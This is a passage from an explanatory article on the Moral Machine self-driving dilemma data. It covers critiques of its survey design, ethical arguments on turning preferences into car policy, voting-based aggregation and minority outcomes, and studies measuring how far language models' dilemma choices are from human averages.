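The slider users were also a selected group, because only about a quarter of all users volunteered for the survey. Bigman and Gray's main samples were far smaller but resembled the general populations of two countries much more closely.

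Even so, the two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests:

| Attribute | Chose equal treatment in study 2 | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | Equality |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equality |
| Status | 84.7% | Equality |
| Age | 61.1% | Favour the young |
| Lawfulness | At most 46.9% | Favour the lawful |
| Number | 17.9% | Favour more lives |

Only age divides them. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore it, while most slider users apparently did not.

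### What a car would do if it treated people equally

*Nature*'s readers might take "treat equally" to mean that the car should toss a coin, stay in its lane or save the larger group. Some later researchers have specified one meaning. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how groups reason together with an AI teammate, responded to criticism of forced choices by giving participants a "treat equally" option, which it defined as randomisation.

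Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman tried to separate these meanings in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis* on 19 November 2025. Bigman had also contributed to the 2020 critique. The paper replaces "equality" with impartiality, as defined by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Under his definition, a choice is impartial with respect to a consideration if that consideration has no influence on it. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a choice, so a car also needs a rule for making one.

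If a car is heading for a woman and can swerve into a man, choosing at random gives each a 50% chance of survival. Under a rule of inaction, the car stays on course and kills the woman, though not because she is a woman. Both rules are impartial, but only the first gives the two people equal chances. If one person is on one side and three are on the other, choosing at random kills the three half the time. Rules can also be combined. If staying on course would kill a mother and her child, while swerving left or right would kill only one of them, the car could first rule out staying on course and then choose left or right at random.

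In November 2023, the authors surveyed 102 people to see which rules people accept. Each person answered nine questions, one for each pairing of three dilemmas with three impartial rules. The dilemmas were whether to save a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. In each question, participants could save either person or choose the impartial rule on offer: inaction, random choice, or alternating between the two kinds of victim.

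| Question type | Chose the impartial rule |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68.08% |
| Rule: inaction | 76.14% |
| Rule: random choice | 66.99% |
| Rule: alternation | 61.11% |
| Dilemma: gender | 89.54% |
| Dilemma: status | 73.53% |
| Dilemma: age | 41.17% |

Inaction was the most popular rule, although participants never compared the three rules side by side. The result for age is more surprising because 58.83% preferred to save the child, whereas most people in both of Bigman and Gray's surveys had chosen equal treatment. The researchers suggest that people may like equality in general but find it less attractive once they see the rule that would implement it.

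That explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it, because no participant answered the original "treat equally" question. The sample is also small. The status result is hard to compare with the Moral Machine's, because a doctor differs from a homeless person in usefulness to others as well as in status, and because the 2018 estimate left doctors out. The study does give a reason to doubt that the 61.1% and 77.3% for age measured support for any particular way of programming a car.

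### From preferences to policy

Even a survey with better questions records only what people want. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that no set of preferences can establish by itself what a car ought to do. They call inferring an "ought" from facts alone the naturalistic fallacy. The argument "most users spared the young, so cars should spare the young" is invalid for the same reason as "few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical".

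One could repair the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect human preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have accepted slavery. They apply the point to the hierarchical model and the voting system that other researchers built from Moral Machine responses. They see no fallacy in using such models to summarise a culture's preferences, but if a culture values a minority less, a car built on the summary would also give that minority less weight. Leaving race out of the dilemmas avoids this result, but the choice to leave it out is an ethical decision that did not come from the data.

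Calling the fitted values "utilities" doesn't help either. In a choice model, utility measures only people's preferences, which may come from prejudice, whereas in utilitarian ethics it means something good in itself, such as happiness.

The objection rules out deriving policy directly from survey results, and it applies to the finding that 97.9% wanted men and women treated equally as much as to the Moral Machine's results. Preferences can still be relevant, because an argument for a policy can combine facts about them with ethical premises.

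*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a procedure for doing this. It adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. CREP starts instead from the public's judgements and aims for a defensible policy without settling which ethical theory is true.

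Researchers first screen the preferences for unrepresentative samples, misunderstandings and wording effects. Policymakers and other deliberators, who may include members of the public, then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. A preference gains weight as more theories support it, and one that most reasonable theories reject is discarded, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases in which some theories support a popular preference and others reject it.

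They tried the procedure on the Moral Machine results using three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours the outcome with the most well-being. Their version of contractualism favours the rule people would choose if they did not know which person in the dilemma they would be. Kantian ethics forbids trading some people's rights for the benefit of others.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Verdict |
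|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | For | For, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |

On the number of people saved, they side with the two theories that agree with the public. A strict egalitarian would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five, but only 2 of 109 participants in an earlier study of intensive-care decisions chose to do so. They suggest that a car might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

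The screening step is the weak part of this trial. Savulescu and colleagues judged the data robust because preferences kept their direction across demographic groups, and because users who read written descriptions answered like those who relied on pictures. Neither check changes the available answers, as Bigman and Gray did by letting people choose equal treatment. Hölzer argues that screening should include that option. The verdict on number would probably stand, since most people still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equality. The verdict on gender does not depend on public support. For age, the size and even the direction of the majority depend on the question, so public opinion is as unsettled as the theories it is compared with.

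In the book that Hölzer reviews, Paulo and Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker for such cases. Because the right to equality includes protection against discrimination, they conclude that cars should ignore age. Hölzer doubts that this adds an independent reason, since Kantian ethics already forbids distinguishing between people by age. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give no further weight to personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable.

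## The data as a yardstick for voting procedures and language models

Researchers have also used the Moral Machine responses as a standard for machines. Some aggregate the responses, combining many people's preferences into a single rule that a car could follow. Others only measure how far a language model's choices are from the human average.

### One rule from 1.3 million voters

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The authors treated these people as voters and intended the system as a last resort, for when a car has no technical way out of a dilemma and no law settles it.

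The procedure has four steps: collect comparisons, learn each voter's preferences, summarise them, and apply the summary to new dilemmas. The website had already done the collecting. For the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues described each outcome by 23 numbers: whether the group is in the car or on the crossing, what its signal shows, how many of each of the 20 characters it contains, and how many characters there are in total. A voter's weights, β, turn the numbers for an outcome x into an average value, β·x, and the model adds random noise. The probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome z is

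P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An advantage of 1 gives 84%.

The summary is the average of all 1.3 million sets of weights. In an emergency, a car can apply this one set of weights to each available outcome and pick the outcome with the highest value, because it has no time to consult every voter's model.

The authors proved that this calculation gives the same result as a vote would. The summary model implies a distribution of rankings, as if a whole electorate had ranked the outcomes. The outcome with the highest average value then wins, or ties for first place, under most familiar voting rules, including plurality voting, which counts first places, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. Designers therefore don't have to choose between these rules, but the proof doesn't show that the summary model represents the voters.

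The researchers compared the summary with a slower calculation. They repeatedly drew a voter at random, used that voter's model to generate a ranking, and applied the Borda count to the resulting rankings. On 3,000 test cases, the summary picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% of the time with ten. The test measures the error introduced by the averaging step. It doesn't measure held-out accuracy, because it compares two sets of model predictions and involves no new human choices.

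A better test would compare the system's decisions with the voters' own verdict, but nobody knew that verdict. Finding it would have required all 1.3 million people to judge the same outcomes, and each had answered only about 14 of the millions of possible dilemmas.

Fourteen answers are also very few for estimating 23 weights. In the authors' simulations with 20 voters and 20 features, models based on 30 answers per voter found the right collective winner among five outcomes 74.6% of the time, and models based on 100 answers did so 88.2% of the time. Moral Machine users gave fewer answers each, but there were far more users, so the authors expect much of the noise to cancel out. That is reasonable for careless mistakes, but not for errors that many people share, such as any bias that the forced choice introduced.

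The method suits cases where a few informed people answer many questions. Some of the same researchers used it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, to help decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90% of their answers correctly.

### How averaging treats a minority

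In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) object to the averaging step. They imagine a population split into a majority and a minority, each unanimous, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree.

Suppose 70% of people care only about sparing pedestrians over passengers, and 30% care only about keeping the car in its lane. With the pedestrian weight first and the lane weight second, the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). The average is

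0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

Only the direction of the average affects the car's choices. The two groups' directions are 90° apart, and the average points 23° away from the majority's. If dilemmas vary evenly in every direction, the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%, which is less than its 30% share of the population.

The shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. If the minority also favours passengers, with weights of (−0.87, 0.50), the groups are 150° apart and the minority wins only about 13% of disputes.

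These percentages assume that the stakes vary continuously, but in the Moral Machine both attributes have only two levels. Every dispute in the first example would then be a full 0.7 against a full 0.3, so the minority would never win.

Still, a proportional share is a demanding standard that ordinary majority voting doesn't meet. If people voted on each dilemma separately, the 70% would win every dispute, so averaging can give a minority more influence than a majority vote would. The 98.2% agreement with the Borda count doesn't resolve the objection, because with two outcomes the Borda count is a majority vote.

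People who know how the system works may also misstate their preferences. In the example, the majority could claim to dislike staying in the lane and report weights of (0.90, −0.43). If the minority answers honestly, the average becomes

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0)

This points exactly where the majority wants, and no other answer would help the minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group could gain by changing its answers. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no such situation exists.

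The result about strategic answers points to a risk for future systems and does not show a defect in the released data. The 2017 system inferred weights from people's choices instead of asking for them, and Moral Machine users had little reason to expect a car to follow their answers. The result about honest answers is more relevant to that system, although real groups are never so uniform.

Other rules have their own drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate in this two-group setting, but the median is always the majority's weight. Having one randomly chosen person decide would let the minority win 30% of disputes on average and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would leave life-and-death policy to chance.

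### Measuring a language model's distance from people

To test a language model, researchers generate dilemmas by rules like the website's, describe them in words and ask the model to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". They discard replies that choose neither, compute nine AMCEs from the rest, and compare this preference vector with the human one. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance:

D = √((m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²)

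Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. A distance of zero means the averages are identical.

Two models can have the same distance for very different reasons:

| | Age | Gender | Other seven AMCEs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.49 | 0.12 | Published values | 0 |
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.12 | Same as people | 0.49 |
| Model B | 0.49 | 0.61 | Same as people | 0.49 |

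Model A ignores age, which is what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to do. Model B spares women in about 80% of gender dilemmas, while Moral Machine users spared them in 56%.

For comparison, a model that chose by tossing a coin would have nine AMCEs of zero and a distance of about 1.1 from the published human AMCEs. One that ignored age, gender, fitness and status but otherwise matched people exactly would have a distance of about 0.6.

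The measure also compares a single model with an average of people who disagree. If 75% of people spare the young, the human AMCE is 0.50. A model that always sides with that majority has an AMCE of 1, so its consistency counts as an error.

### What the tests found

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) applied an early version of this test to four older models. The choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people's, followed by those of Llama 2 and then PaLM 2. On most attributes, GPT-4's preferences were in the same direction as people's but stronger.

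PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked for reasons, its explanation for saving the smaller group was often that fewer people would die. Its AMCE for number therefore seems to reflect a failure to compare the groups correctly. Such a failure affects the distance in the same way as an unusual moral preference would.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. The model closest to people's choices was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, at a distance of 0.6. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, so at least half of the open models were farther from people than coin flips would be. Open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) did as well as the proprietary ones. Newer versions were not always closer. For example, the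 distance of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1.

In their results, Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3.2 model had the same distance, 1.2, but different faults. Claude strongly favoured humans over pets and women over men, and it favoured less fit people and people of lower status. The Llama model leaned towards pets and men.

In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices depend on the role it is playing. Each prompt gave the model one of 14 personas, which formed seven opposing pairs such as "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". They gave three models 10,000 dilemmas per persona and compared the answers with those of Moral Machine users from the corresponding group.

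Conservative and progressive users had made similar choices, but GPT-4o's preference vectors for the two personas were 0.48 apart. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. GPT-4o was 1.16 from progressive users with the progressive persona, and 0.85 from users in general without a persona. This is good evidence that a short instruction can change the result, although the researchers tried only one wording for assigning personas.

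The Llama 2 results are much weaker, because the model gave a valid answer to 93% of dilemmas without a persona but to only 7% as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. Small differences between models should also be treated with caution, because the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was at a distance of 1.02 from people in this study and no more than 0.9 in Ahmad and Takemoto's.

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The distance D fell as the number of parameters S rose:

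D ∝ S^−0.10

A tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models.

When the analysis allows for differences between model families, the predicted distance from people is about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. On average, models are closer to people than a coin flip is only somewhere above 10 billion parameters. Even the largest would typically be farther from people than the imaginary model that ignores age, gender, fitness and status.

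Models that reason at length before answering made judgments closer to people's, especially if the models were small. The coefficients that Takemoto reports imply that the distance between model and human judgments was about 30% shorter for reasoning models at 1 billion parameters and 9% shorter at 100 billion. Release date made no clear difference after accounting for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The study also had to rely on published estimates for the size of proprietary models.

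All these tests compared models with a worldwide average or with broad groups of users. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* tested whether models answer differently depending on the language of the question. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages, and presented the two options in both orders, which made 98,440 questions. To discourage refusals, they supplied the start of the answer, up to the words "it should save".

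They measured six preferences as percentages and left out legality, inaction and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, so their scores cannot be compared with the nine-part distances. Most of the 19 models did not align well with people. Alignment varied between languages, but they found no strong evidence that it was worse in languages with little training data.

| Test | Models covered |
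|---|---|
| Takemoto, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 |
| Ahmad and Takemoto | 52 models, including GPT-3.5 to o1, Claude 3 and 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, Llama 2 to 3.3, Gemma, Vicuna, Mistral, Command R+ and Phi-3.5 |
| *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* | 19 models: GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 2 to 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, Phi-3 and 3.5, Qwen 2 |
| Kim, Kwon and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 |
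| Takemoto, 2026 | 75 configurations, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek |

### Whether agreement measures ethics

A machine learning benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring performance on it. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers who use the Moral Machine as a benchmark treat survey data as a substitute for moral facts.

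In his view, they also misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone onto the track to save the five. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what explains the difference. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. If people have these intuitions, this principle explains them, but that doesn't establish which choice is right. LaCroix therefore considers it a category mistake to use people's answers to check whether a machine behaves ethically.

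His claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design is too strong for some Moral Machine questions. For example, Savulescu and colleagues found that all three of their moral theories implied the same answer on whether to favour women over men. But the objection requires only that the human average can be a poor guide. A model that ignored gender would score worse than one that spared women 56% of the time, although nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore gender.

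LaCroix accepts that the data could be the right tool if there are no objective moral facts and social acceptability is the best available standard. But he says that researchers often present a finding about people's opinions as a finding about ethics. He worries that a company could eventually call its car "ethical" because it did well on such a test.

A narrower defence is that the distance only describes similarity. Takemoto's 2026 paper says the distance measures agreement with the respondents' aggregate preferences, not with a universal moral standard. The multilingual study likewise calls the human data descriptive rather than prescriptive. On this reading the measure is legitimate, because whether two sets of averages are similar is a factual question.

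Some of the same research goes further. Ahmad and Takemoto write that larger models generally make "better ethical decisions", and the scaling study recommends larger or reasoning models for safety-critical uses partly because their distances are shorter. Both conclusions require an argument that cars should follow the average respondent, and neither paper provides one.

The nine AMCEs describe a model's preferences more informatively than the distance does. Between two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AMCE for pedestrians over passengers changed from −0.7 to 0.7, which means the model went from saving passengers about 85% of the time to saving pedestrians about 85% of the time. Because the human value is 0.1, these opposite policies enter the distance formula as similar errors of 0.8 and 0.6.
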